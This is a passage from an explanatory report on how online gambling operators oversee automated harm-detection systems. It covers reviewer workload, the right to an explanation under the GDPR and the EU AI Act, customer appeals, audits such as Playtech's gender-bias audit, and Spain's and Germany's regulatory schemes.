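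Better screens don't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that uses a computer. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but barely improved their final accuracy. An operator that only asked its reviewers how confident they felt would overestimate how much the interface had improved their accuracy.

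One recent experiment is more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people check whether a creditor has met the legal requirements for winning a case against someone who never responded to the lawsuit. The tool supplied citations, and reviewers were more accurate and 24% to 34% faster when they used it. They raised fewer false alarms, with no sign that they missed more real problems. The tool helped them check particular requirements against documents. A reviewer who sees only a risk score of 87 has nothing comparable to check, but could check a list of the deposits that produced the score.

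The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. None of these experiments involved gambling, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most studies of oversight use artificial tasks. A compliance employee has some advantages over the participants, since she does the job every day and can phone the customer, but she also works through a constant queue for months on end.

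### Sixty reviewers or twelve

Suppose the hypothetical operator with a million customers gets its 72,500 flags every month and wants an employee to spend six minutes on each. That is long enough to read a customer's recent deposits and messages, but usually not to phone the customer too. The reviews take 435,000 minutes, or 7,250 hours. If each employee has 120 hours a month for reviewing, after meetings, training and holidays, the operator needs about 60 of them.

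With twelve reviewers, the operator has 1,440 hours, or about 72 seconds for each flag. That is slightly longer than Beck and colleagues' participants spent on a table, and they missed most of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules. At £40,000 per employee, 60 reviewers cost £2.4 million a year and twelve cost £480,000. The larger team would cost only £2.40 per customer a year, but an operator that can save £1.9 million will be tempted to hire twelve.

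It could also reduce the number of flags. The table uses the four thresholds from the earlier example.

| Threshold | Flags a month | Reviewers needed at six minutes a case | Time per case with twelve reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 172,500 | 144 | 30 seconds |
| Middle | 72,500 | 60 | 72 seconds |
| High | 24,700 | 21 | 3.5 minutes |
| Very high | 6,970 | 6 | 12 minutes |

At the very high threshold, twelve reviewers could review every case carefully, but the system would miss most of the customers being harmed. The British rule gives operators an incentive to choose this threshold, because the more narrowly they define strong indicators of harm, the fewer reviewers they have to pay.

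A better solution is to use different thresholds for different actions. The system could message everyone above the middle threshold and pause deposits only for those above the high one. Staff would then have 24,700 pauses to review, which would still take 21 people. An operator that won't hire them could make the pauses expire after a few hours, but it shouldn't describe a 72-second review as a safeguard.

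### Testing the reviewers

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other part of the process. Review can fail because it happens at the wrong time, or because reviewers are overloaded or lack information. A gambling operator can test its reviewers in several ways, but no single test is enough.

An operator can have experienced staff examine a random sample of cases thoroughly. Spending 30 minutes on each of 1,000 pauses would take 500 hours, or about four people. If the staff find that 670 of the pauses were wrong, the operator can be fairly sure that the true error rate is between 64% and 70%. But sampling does nothing for customers outside the sample, and it wouldn't satisfy the British code or the ICO's draft test. It is therefore a way to supervise the system and its reviewers, and can't replace case reviews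 where the law requires them.

Random samples also find few of the customers the system has missed. At the middle threshold, 6,000 of the 927,500 unflagged customers are being harmed, so a random sample of 1,000 would include only six or seven of them. The operator would find more by sampling customers just below the threshold, or by reviewing the records of people who later excluded themselves.

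Another method is to plant test cases with known answers in the reviewers' queue. If reviewers lift 35 of 50 pauses that the operator knows to be wrong, they catch about 70% of such mistakes. This is the only one of these methods that directly measures whether reviewers notice errors. But reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes, and checking them takes time away from real customers. The result also depends on which errors the operator plants. Beck and colleagues' participants would have looked reliable if tested on swapped digits but unreliable if tested on the rules, so an operator can easily get a flattering result by choosing which errors to plant.

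Tracking how often staff disagree with the system is easier, since the software already records it. But the rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are any good, as in the earlier example of two operators that both rejected 1% of recommendations. Setting a target makes the problem worse, because staff who are expected to reject 10% of recommendations will reject 10%, including some that were right. Comparing reviewers is more informative. If the software assigns cases at random, and one employee lifts 2% of pauses while a colleague lifts 30%, at least one of them is making a lot of mistakes.

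Finally, someone on duty needs the authority to stop the system. If it normally pauses 30 accounts an hour and suddenly pauses 3,000, that person should not have to wait until morning for a senior manager's approval. One objection is that switching off harm detection leaves customers unprotected. An employee may also be afraid to use a power that could cost her employer a night's revenue or get her blamed for what happens next.

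The operator can deal with much of this by deciding in advance what happens when the system stops. A marketing system can simply send nothing. A harm-detection system needs a fallback, such as keeping existing pauses in place and applying a fixed deposit limit to everyone until the morning. The operator can also require staff to stop the system when it reaches a set number of pauses an hour, so nobody has to defend a personal judgement made at 3 a.m.

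### Whether review adds only delay and someone to blame

One might conclude from this evidence that human review is mostly for show, because it slows down protection, catches few mistakes, and, when something goes wrong, lets the operator blame the employee who approved the decision.

Delay is a serious objection to having staff approve each pause beforehand, but a much weaker one to having them review pauses afterwards. Under the British arrangement the system acts in seconds, so a slow review doesn't delay justified pauses, although it does prolong mistaken ones.

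The complaint about blame is justified when reviewers have no real chance of catching errors. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A reviewer in that position is a moral crumple zone. But the operator created the position and can change it. If it doesn't, the tracing condition suggests that responsibility should lie with the manager who knew how many cases there were and hired only twelve people to review them.

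Review helps only if reviewers can tell right pauses from wrong ones. Of 1,000 pauses at the middle threshold, about 330 are right and 670 wrong. If hurried reviewers lifted 30% of them more or less at random, they would free about 200 customers who were never in trouble and about 100 who were. The sceptic is right about these reviewers, because the operator could get the same result without them by lifting 30% of pauses at random.

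Now suppose reviewers have time to read each file and phone the customer when they are unsure. They lift 500 of the wrong pauses and only 30 of the right ones, freeing about 17 unharmed customers for every harmed customer released by mistake. If the pause would have expired in an hour anyway, the review may not be worth it, since sparing 17 people a short interruption is a small gain if one person then loses his savings. If the restriction would otherwise last for months, the case for review is much stronger, because each mistake it corrects matters far more to the customer.

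## Explanation and appeal for the customer

A customer often knows things that an operator's records leave out, for example that a £5,000 deposit came from an inheritance. She can use this to correct a mistake only if she learns that the operator has restricted her account, finds out why, and has someone to tell.

### Three answers to the question "why?"

Suppose an operator closes a customer's account after a harm-detection model gives her a score of 87, and she asks why. The operator could explain how the system works in general, by telling her that the model turns deposits, playing times and failed payments into a score from 0 to 100 and that the system closes accounts above 80. It could explain this particular decision, perhaps by telling her that her score rose from 40 to 87 in March because her deposits tripled and she played past 3 a.m. on nine nights. Or it could justify the decision,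 perhaps with evidence that people who play as she does are harmed often enough to make closing their accounts reasonable.

A customer may get one kind of explanation without the others. A privacy notice describes how the system works in general, but not how it assessed her. An email citing her late-night play explains the decision, but does little to justify it if she is a nurse who plays after her shift. An operator might also have excellent test results for its model but be unable to work out why she scored 87.

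### How much a company must explain

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person subject to a significant automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description or an explanation of the individual decision. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely settled the question.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good, although its actual assessment was that she could not afford the contract. To explain the assessment, it said only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it refused to tell her more, citing trade secrets. An expert appointed by a Vienna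 court thought she should get the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced over a year, so that she could check Dun & Bradstreet's answer.

The CJEU held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't avoid the duty by pointing out that its system is complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

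A gambling operator could explain a customer's score by rerunning the model with altered records. It might find that she would have scored 74 without her deposits after midnight. But she might also have scored 74 with smaller deposits or fewer failed payments. The operator can choose which of these to mention, and could leave out a factor that would be embarrassing to defend.

The CJEU held that a company can't decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's. The court also ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A gambling operator therefore can't refuse a customer's request solely because its supplier's model is confidential, though the customer may wait a long time for an answer and never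 see the model.

### What happens after an automated decision

If an automated decision rests on a contract or on explicit consent, EU law gives the customer the right to have a person intervene, to put her side of the story and to contest the result. If a national law authorises the decision, that law has to provide the safeguards. This could matter in countries that require operators to intervene automatically. The British version of these rules expressly adds a duty to inform the customer about the decision. British courts may consider the EU judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

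These rights guarantee a review but not a particular result. An operator generally has one month to answer a request under the GDPR, and can take two more if the request is complex.

The EU AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the company using a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's right, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can apply when a system only advises the person who decides.

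But Article 86 applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, which has no entry for gambling. DLA Piper's *Legal Obligations for Online Gambling Operators in the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a tool for detecting problem gambling and fraud may still be high-risk, because it affects users' finances and access to services. That seems doubtful. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) explains that a system has to match a listed use, such as credit scoring, and that affecting an important service isn't enough. The European Commission's draft guidelines define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for services or credit, but a customer who deposits money before she bets owes the operator nothing. Systems used mainly to detect financial fraud are exempt from the credit-scoring entry. Software that infers distress from a customer's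 voice might be high-risk, however, since Annex III includes emotion recognition.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation before December 2027. The starting date for Article 86 was 2 August 2026, and the later postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, but the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part and won't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. Even after that, Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends requiring companies that refuse an explanation to give reasons within a short, fixed time.

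### Three customers

An operator bars one customer because its model classifies her as at risk, though she insists she is fine. It withholds another customer's winnings because of a fraud score, and it reduces how much a third can stake because he keeps winning. The table gives their main rights, assuming that the first two decisions were automated and significant.

| Customer | What they can demand | From whom | How quickly | Who must prove what |
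|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barred as at risk | Her data and score, an explanation and a human review | The operator | Usually one month | The operator must show that it used her data lawfully; in practice, she has to persuade it that she is safe |
| Winnings withheld | The same, and her money | The operator, then a dispute body or court | One month for the explanation; eight weeks for a British operator to resolve the complaint | She must show that she won; the operator must show fraud or a breach of its terms |
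| Stakes cut | His data, perhaps an explanation, and payment for bets already accepted | The operator | Usually one month | He must produce facts that suggest unlawful discrimination |

A barred customer can correct factual errors, such as a refund that the system counted as a deposit. Proving that she doesn't have a gambling problem is harder. Payslips may show that she can afford her losses, but not that she controls her gambling. Even if she convinces the reviewer, she usually has no right to an account with a particular bookmaker.

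The customer with withheld winnings is in a stronger position because she is claiming money under a contract. In an English civil court, the operator would have to show that fraud was more likely than not. If only a third of the customers its model flags are fraudsters, a flag alone can't meet that standard. The operator would need other evidence, such as a stolen card or a duplicate account. British licence conditions also forbid operators to demand information at withdrawal that they could reasonably have asked for earlier.

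A customer may struggle to get an explanation. If an online casino has reported her for suspected money laundering, telling her could be a criminal offence, so staff may have to give her a vague answer. Most delays have more ordinary causes, however, and the Gambling Commission's *Annual report 2024 to 2025* promised work on making operators clearer about identity checks and restrictions, particularly at withdrawal.

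Customers restricted for winning have the weakest claim to an explanation or appeal. Rhodes (2025), the regulator's chief executive, wrote in *Commercial restrictions by betting operators* that operators may restrict customers for commercial reasons unless they discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Winning is not a protected characteristic. The regulator had collected data on almost 15 million active accounts at some of the largest online bookmakers and found that 4.31% had been restricted. The most common restriction was a cut in the maximum stake, and more than half of these cuts left the customer with less than a tenth of the normal limit.

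About 47% of the restricted customers were in profit over the lifetime of their accounts, compared with 25% of all active customers. Since 51% of the restricted customers were losing money, operators must be looking at more than past profits. A losing customer whose limit falls from £500 to £5 may have no idea why.

DLA Piper thinks an operator must explain an automated cut in betting limits and offer human review. This is right only if the cut significantly affects the customer, which is more plausible for someone who earns a living from betting. In any case, "you win too often" may be a complete and accurate explanation, and the customer can't demand that the operator justify the cut.

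### Explanations that teach evasion

Telling people what would have changed the result, as the CJEU suggested, helps honest customers but also people who want to avoid detection. If an operator tells a customer that it would not have paused her account had she deposited £900 rather than £1,000, she learns roughly where the threshold is. Next time she may deposit £900 there and the rest with another bookmaker. A gang using stolen cards could adjust its payments in the same way.

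An operator can give reasons for a decision without revealing how much each factor counted. "Your deposits rose sharply and you played late on nine nights" gives the customer something to dispute. The Gambling Commission already publishes the main markers of harm, so naming them reveals little. If a case depends on the exact weights, the operator can show them to a data protection authority or court, though the customer then has to trust someone else to check them.

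Operators have a better reason to keep fraud models secret than to hide harm-detection models. A thief who avoids a flag still has the stolen money, whereas a customer who avoids one by depositing less and no longer gambling late at night has done what the system was meant to encourage, provided she hasn't moved her gambling elsewhere. British data protection law reflects part of this difference, since it lets companies withhold information that would be likely to prejudice the detection of crime, and gambling too much isn't a crime.

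### Appeals against protection

A customer who is chasing losses has a strong motive to appeal against a pause, and winning the appeal could cost him his savings. He could make a persuasive case by sending a bank statement on which a new loan looks like income, or by saying that he was only having a bad week. If the operator restored access whenever someone objected, the pause would mainly stop people who weren't desperate to gamble.

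The operator can keep the pause on a customer's gambling in force during the appeal, as the British guidance allows. Suppose 300 paused customers appeal, of whom 100 are being harmed and would each lose £500 if they could play during the week it takes to decide. Lifting every pause immediately would spare the other 200 a week without betting on that site, but the 100 being harmed would lose £50,000 in total. For a similar reason, British rules already make customers wait 24 hours before an increase in their own deposit limit takes effect.

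This argument depends on the appeal being quick. A pause that lasts eight weeks because nobody has opened the file is hard to tell from a closure, so the operator should set itself a deadline of perhaps a week. A reviewer should not treat a customer's insistence that he is fine as evidence of addiction, because then no honest answer could help him. It would be fairer to tell him in advance what evidence would count, and to give the decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the customer's deposits.

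A pause on gambling does not justify keeping a customer's money. If he has £2,000 in winnings and no one suspects fraud, the operator can send it to his bank while the account stays closed to bets. Leaving it in the account would give him another reason to fight the pause and something to gamble with if he succeeded.

### From the operator to the court

A British customer must complain to the operator first. If the operator hasn't resolved the complaint within eight weeks, or gives its final answer sooner, the customer can go to an independent dispute-resolution body. The best known, the Independent Betting Adjudication Service (IBAS), is free to customers, and operators pay for it through annual registration fees, according to the Gambling Commission. It is not ideal for one side of a dispute to fund the service, but the annual fee doesn't depend on who wins.

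These dispute bodies mainly handle complaints about bets, payments and terms, so they are more useful to a customer whose winnings were withheld than to one who thinks the operator should have stopped her from gambling. The government proposed a gambling ombudsman in 2023, partly to fill this gap. Under the new system, the government rather than the Commission accredits dispute bodies, but the law firm Wiggin still describes an ombudsman only as a possibility.

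France's gaming mediator received 1,856 requests in 2025, 20% more than in 2024, according to SoloAzar's *France* (2026). Many concerned blocked or closed accounts and withdrawal problems. A player can go to the mediator if the operator hasn't answered a written complaint within 20 days, and the average case then takes 30 days. The mediator rejected 843 requests, about 90% of them because the player hadn't complained to the operator in writing first. Operators could prevent many of these rejections by including the address for written complaints in the message that announces a restriction.

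The mediator's proposals don't bind either side, though the share accepted rose from 46% to 64%. Either side can also withdraw, and a right of appeal is much less useful to the customer if the company can leave when it expects to lose. One bookmaker, Winamax, withdrew from 126 cases, more than a third of its total, and the mediator criticised it for undermining the process.

The regulator, the Gambling Commission, doesn't decide individual disputes, so it is a poor place to seek repayment. It uses complaints to find out where operators may be breaking the rules. The Commission reports receiving 7,180 complaints in 2025, including 1,791 about withdrawals and other financial transactions and 651 about safer gambling tools or the way operators had dealt with customers at risk. Complaints of this last kind rose from 147 between July and September 2025 to 206 in the same months of 2026. The Commission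 warns that its data is incomplete, since most people complain to the operator first.

The Gambling Commission also has an incomplete view of what happens at the dispute bodies. In *Performance and outcomes of ADR entities, specifically eCOGRA*, a response to a freedom of information request, it said that it doesn't collect dispute information directly from eCOGRA, one of these bodies, and referred the requester to eCOGRA's published reports.

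A customer can also sue. In England and Wales, the small claims procedure generally covers claims of up to £10,000, which is enough for most withheld winnings. It is much less useful to a customer who wants to know why a model gave her a score of 87, because she may have to pay a fee and prepare a case to get a short explanation, while she can complain to the data protection regulator for free.

### The customer who never complains

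None of this helps the customer in the earlier example much. She lost £40,000 while her score stayed at 84, just under her operator's threshold of 85. Nobody contacted her, so she had nothing to appeal against. She may discover the score if she later asks for her data, but by then the money is gone, and the right to contest an automated decision is of little use when the operator took no action.

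There may be many people like her. According to Parameter, an algorithm used by the French gambling regulator, ANJ, identified 600,000 at-risk players in the second half of 2025, while operators reported only 89,000 excessive gamblers over 2024 and 2025. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but ANJ considered 300,000 of the players it identified "clearly excessive". Even if all 89,000 were among them, operators would have found fewer than a third. Few such people seek help through the complaints system. Focus Gaming News' *French ombudsman tells operators to move faster on account suspensions* notes that an earlier report by the French mediator found that referrals about addiction remained low.

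This makes complaints a misleading guide to how well a system works. At the middle threshold, the hypothetical operator with a million customers wrongly flags 48,500 people. If 2% of them complain, it gets 970 complaints. At the high threshold, it wrongly flags 9,700 people and, at the same complaint rate, gets 194 complaints. Complaints fall by 80%, but the number of harmed customers it misses rises from 6,000 to 15,000.

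## Records, audits and monitoring by regulators

Harmed customers seldom complain, so an employee, an outside auditor or a regulator has to look for the ones a system has missed. Whoever does this depends on records that the operator chose to keep months earlier.

### What to record about one decision

Suppose a system pauses a customer's deposits, and a year later a court wants to know whether the pause was justified. The table lists the records an investigator would need to reconstruct the decision.

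| Record | Example | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Three deposits of £200, all after midnight | Whether the data were correct |
| Model version | Version 4.2, installed on 3 March | Whether an update caused the pause |
| Score | 87 | Whether the same inputs still produce the same score |
| Threshold | 80, set by the head of compliance on 10 January | Who chose it, and on what evidence |
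| Action | Deposits blocked for 72 hours; message sent | Whether the system followed the operator's policy |
| Override | A named reviewer lifted the pause at 9:40 a.m. because the customer had switched bookmakers | Whether the review was more than a formality |
| Outcome | No further markers of harm in three months | Whether the pause was probably a mistake |

The inputs are easy to lose because an operator's data keep changing. If the customer's bank reverses one deposit the next day, her account may show only £400, and nobody could tell why the system reacted. The operator therefore has to store the data as the model received them. It also has to make sure the supplier keeps old versions of the model. The outcome is the most useful entry for judging the system as a whole, because the other entries show what the system did but not whether its decision was right.

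An operator that keeps these records only for customers it flags would have nothing on a customer who lost £40,000 while her score stayed just below the threshold. Storing a daily score for each of a million customers produces 365 million entries a year. At one kilobyte each, they would take up 365 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Privacy is a better reason than storage cost to limit these records, because the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and a daily estimate of whether someone has a gambling problem is sensitive. An operator can reduce the risk by replacing names with codes and limiting who can match the codes to names.

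The EU AI Act's logging duties are less specific than this list. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It doesn't mention scores, thresholds or overrides. It gives a detailed list only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, which must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified it. The logging duties have the same delayed start as the Act's rules on human oversight, and they probably don't cover harm detection either.

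The Act generally requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. That is short for gambling disputes, since English law usually allows six years to bring a contract claim. In RTM's case, the High Court examined in 2025 what the customer had clicked in July 2017, and Sky Betting and Gaming couldn't show it.

### Four ways to check a system

Records are useful only if someone examines them. The word "audit" often covers several kinds of check, which differ in who carries them out and what they can miss.

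| Check | Who does it | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Employees or contractors who report to the operator's management and didn't build the system | Periodically | The operator can keep bad results to itself |
| External audit | An independent firm, usually reporting to a regulator or the public | Often once a year | A fault can last until the next audit |
| Certification | A laboratory that tests a product against a standard | Before release and after major changes | It covers only the version tested |
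| Continuous supervision | A regulator with regular access to operators' data | Constantly or at short intervals | The regulator needs the staff and software to interpret the data |

If the faulty e-wallet update from the earlier example arrived in February, an external auditor who visits every January would find the fault eleven months later. A certificate issued before the update would not cover it. A regulator that received weekly figures might notice within days that the number of flags had fallen, but would need someone to find out why.

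Malta, where many online operators are licensed, combines several of these checks. The Malta Gaming Authority's *Regulatory Oversight* (2026) describes full-scope audits, in which firms approved by the regulator follow its manual to check finances, player protection, money-laundering controls and IT. The regulator also reviews particular topics across the industry, which in 2025 included operators' systems for detecting players who need protection. The five topics for 2026 are cash, cryptocurrency, esports, athletes who bet on their own sport, and the reporting of disputes. An operator whose harm-detection model deteriorated in 2026 would therefore rely mainly on the full-scope audit to find the problem.

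### Three lines of defence

Banks often organise their internal checks into three lines of defence. The staff who take a risk, for example by approving loans, must also control it. A risk and compliance department sets limits and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors examine the work of both groups and report to the board. At a gambling operator, the managers who choose a model and its threshold would be the first line, the compliance team would test their choices, and the auditors would check that the tests had taken place.

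Finance experts brought a similar idea to a gambling industry roundtable in 2016, according to *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021). They were thinking of the faulty credit-risk models that banks relied on before the 2008 financial crisis. An industry leader quoted in the paper counts the lines differently, as compliance or finance teams, internal auditors and external experts. The advantage of this version is that someone from outside the company always sees the model.

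The arrangement works only if the people in each line are independent. If the head of compliance sets the threshold, as she did in the example above, her own department can hardly challenge it. All three lines may also rely on the same bad evidence. If a supplier claims its model misses 5% of harmed customers, the manager may repeat the figure, the compliance team may file it and the auditors may confirm that it is on file, without anyone testing the model. Banks had three lines of defence before 2008, and a British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the system had given them a misplaced sense of security.

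### Playtech audits its own model

Percy and colleagues give one of the few detailed accounts of an audit of a harm-detection model. Most of them worked for the supplier Playtech, so this was an internal audit that the company chose to publish.

The paper describes an "accountability ecosystem" with four groups that can hold a developer to account: the company's board and senior managers; its investors, customers and business partners; civil society, including journalists and campaigners; and government. Each group has different tools, from internal audits to investigative journalism, and these tools work better together. For example, a journalist can expose a fraud that a company's auditors missed, and published accounts give journalists something to investigate.

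Percy and colleagues argue that internal audit should come before external accreditation. They point to Facebook, which cooperated with a broad civil rights audit between 2018 and 2020 and got a mostly negative response from campaigners. They think the company opened itself to outside scrutiny before it had found and begun to fix its own weaknesses. They propose that companies first hire outside experts to examine narrow questions over several years and report to management. Auditors who worked for many companies could then compare them, and those comparisons could become the basis for accreditation.

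This order makes sense for a company that wants to improve, because an outside auditor can do little with a model that nobody has documented. It also suits a supplier that wants to keep its early results private. But customers use the system in the meantime, so a regulator has no obvious reason to wait until the company is ready. The evidence for this order is also thin. The paper's other example is an ethics board that Google cancelled in 2019, but people objected to some members' positions on civil rights and their military connections, which an internal audit wouldn't have changed.

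The audit itself had six steps:

1. Choose which algorithms to examine. Playtech chose a model that estimates players' risk of problem gambling.
2. Choose the groups to compare. It started with men and women, partly because of concern that gambling data mostly reveal the patterns of male players.
3. Define bias and decide how much to tolerate. It compared how often the model was right about each sex, and allowed a difference of two percentage points.
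4. Measure the bias.
5. Decide what to do about it, considering the costs.
6. Keep monitoring, and record the limitations.

The difference was within the limit at a site focused on slots, but not at a bingo site with 18,275 players in the data. There, the model flagged 53.7% of the women who went on to exclude themselves but only 46.5% of the men. The model didn't use the players' gender and couldn't easily have inferred it from their play, so leaving gender out of a model doesn't guarantee that it works equally well for men and women.

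Playtech first tried adding gender to the data, but this narrowed the difference only by making the model worse at detecting at-risk women. It then trained three models, one on women, one on men and one on people who hadn't stated their gender. All three rated each player and the highest risk rating counted, so the operator didn't need to know anyone's gender. The difference in true positive rates fell from 7.2 to 4.0 percentage points, with a small loss of overall accuracy. The loss presumably came from extra false flags, since one high rating out of three was enough to flag a player.

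The 44% result is less impressive than it sounds, because the remaining difference was still twice the limit Playtech had set. The figures in the paper also imply that only about 350 men at the bingo site had excluded themselves, so part of the difference may have been due to chance. But outsiders can make these criticisms only because Playtech set the limit in advance and published the figures.

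A second investigation found a mistake that accuracy figures would not have shown. Playtech plotted the model's estimate of a player's risk against the share of their gambling that took place at night. The estimated risk fell for people who gambled almost exclusively at night, which gambling experts doubted was right. One possible explanation was that the model had learned from self-exclusions, which may fail to identify the most serious and intense players. As a temporary measure, Playtech advised operators to watch their few most intense players even if the model didn't rate them as high-risk.

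### What the markers-of-harm standard adds

Percy and colleagues hoped that methods like these would lead to shared standards. The European standard on markers of harm is a step towards them. National standards bodies had until May 2026 to adopt it. The standard is voluntary, but SBC News' *Landmark EGBA player safety initiative comes to fruition* (2026) reports that members of the operators' trade body treat it as a necessary baseline.

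An auditor can use the standard as a checklist for how an operator analyses the nine markers. One of its stated aims is to stop operators from claiming that they never analysed the data. Regulators can also make compliance mandatory.

But the standard leaves thresholds to the operator, prescribes no interventions and doesn't say how many harmed customers a model may miss. For machine learning, CEN requires only that all the markers are available to the model, which may give some of them no weight. An operator could therefore follow the standard with a model that detects hardly anyone. CEN acknowledges that following the standard doesn't guarantee a good responsible gambling policy.

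### Why certifying a model is harder than certifying a game

Gambling already has a well-established system for certifying games. To test a random number generator, a laboratory reads the source code and runs statistical tests on a very large number of results. In a card game, for example, each of the 52 cards should come up about equally often, and earlier cards shouldn't help anyone predict the next one. For a slot game, the laboratory also calculates the return to player, which is the share of stakes the game pays back in the long run, and checks that the game's rules would produce it.

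A testing laboratory records a digital fingerprint of a game's approved files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector can compare it with the fingerprint of the game customers are playing. In Britain, an independent laboratory normally has to test a new game before release, and operators must monitor whether games pay out as expected.

A harm-detection model is harder to approve in this way. Retraining changes the files, so the old fingerprint no longer matches, and a supplier that retrained its model every week would need 52 certificates a year. The laboratory also has no clear right answer to test the model against. A fair deck should produce the ace of spades once in 52 draws on average, but the evidence about which customers are being harmed, such as questionnaires and self-exclusions, is imperfect.

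A random number generator works the same way whoever is playing, but a model that flags harmed customers can perform differently when the customers change, even if the software doesn't. The earlier model flagged 80% of harmed customers and 5% of the rest. At an operator where 3% of customers were being harmed, about a third of its flags were right. With the same error rates, only 14% would be right at an operator where 1% are being harmed. The error rates can also change, as they did for the Quebec model that researchers retested after 30 months.

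One solution is to approve the procedure for updating a model instead of each version. A regulator could allow a supplier to install a retrained model without further permission if it still flagged at least 75% of a set of customers known to have been harmed, and no more than 6% of a set of other customers. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one. The supplier must not be able to train the model on the test cases, and the regulator would have to replace them regularly so that they resemble current customers.

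Testing laboratories have begun to take an interest in harm detection. GLI's *The Promise and the Limits of AI in Responsible Gambling* (2026), from the laboratory that tested Mindway's software, recommends asking what data a system uses, how the operator sets risk thresholds and how much review by trained people takes place before an intervention. These are good questions for an auditor, but they include no standard for deciding whether a system passes.

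### Spain's common model

Some regulators go beyond auditors and laboratories. Spain's gambling regulator, the DGOJ, plans to require every operator to run the same harm-detection model. The legal basis is a royal decree on safer gambling (BOE, 2023), which has separate articles on detecting risky behaviour and on the measures that follow.

ACMA described the Spanish project as a real-time oversight system that would analyse over 60 indicators. The plan has since become more modest. The DGOJ opened a first consultation in August 2025 (BOE, *Anuncio de la Dirección General de Ordenación del Juego*, 2025). *DGOJ advances AI Gambling Risks Project on unclear timeline* (SBC News, 2025) put the number of variables at 60. The model had 48 by October 2026, when the regulator reopened the consultation after a data protection review (Tupikova, *Spain Reopens Consultation on the 48-Variable Algorithm*,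 2026).

Under the DGOJ's proposal, operators would run the risk detection model themselves in the first seven days of each month, using each player's activity over the previous 183 days. Evans (2026), in *DGOJ moves to end operator-by-operator gambling risk detection under new consultation*, reports that respondents to the first consultation raised concerns about cost and the model's accuracy. The model was still a proposal when the second consultation closed on 22 October 2026.

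DGOJ (2026) says that it trained the algorithm on real data from more than 500 people, a small group for a model with 48 variables (roughly ten people for each). Focus Gaming News reports in *Spanish regulator to add indicators to ambitious AI gambling surveillance system* that the algorithm is XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many simple decision trees. When the model identifies a player, the operator would have to take measures such as restricting promotions or certain payment methods.

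A monthly test can find long-term problems but is too slow for a sudden crisis. A customer who starts chasing losses on 8 April wouldn't be assessed until 1 May at the earliest, 23 days later. The customer with the score of 84 lost her £40,000 in three weeks. Operators would still need a faster system of their own.

Spain is also introducing a simpler control that the authorities run directly. BOE's *Real Decreto 520/2026, de 24 de junio* (2026) provides for joint limits on a player's total deposits across all operators. The system that adds up the deposits went live in October 2026, according to Tupikova's *Spain Launches Cross-Operator Deposit Limit and Player Portal* (2026). The limit takes effect in March 2027, according to Dawson's *Spain to introduce new online gambling deposit limits next March* (2026). A joint limit can stop someone who deposits a little at each of ten sites, even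 if their behaviour might look normal to each site.

Both projects depend on the quality of operators' data. Spanish operators keep standardised files that government inspectors can check, and DGOJ's *Guía de calidad para el correcto reporte de los datos del SCI* (2026) explains the main checks in 90 pages. If one operator records a cancelled withdrawal as a new deposit, even a good common model will assess that operator's customers incorrectly.

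### Germany and the Netherlands

Germany has had joint deposit limits for longer. Its sixteen states agreed new gambling rules that took effect in July 2021, and a joint authority now supervises online operators. A central file contains each player's monthly deposit limit, which is normally no more than €1,000 across all operators. If a customer has deposited €700 at one site and tries to deposit €400 at another, the second operator has to check the file and refuse. Another file prevents people from playing at two sites at once, and a national register lists people operators must exclude.

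These files enforce fixed rules but don't detect harm. A customer who lives on benefits could lose €900 every month without reaching the standard limit. The German rules therefore also require online operators to use an automated system, based on scientific findings, to detect gambling addiction early. But each operator chooses and runs its own system, so the authority knows a customer's total deposits but has no common measure of her risk. It can penalise an operator that breaks the rules, but has no power over a customer's play at an unlicensed site.

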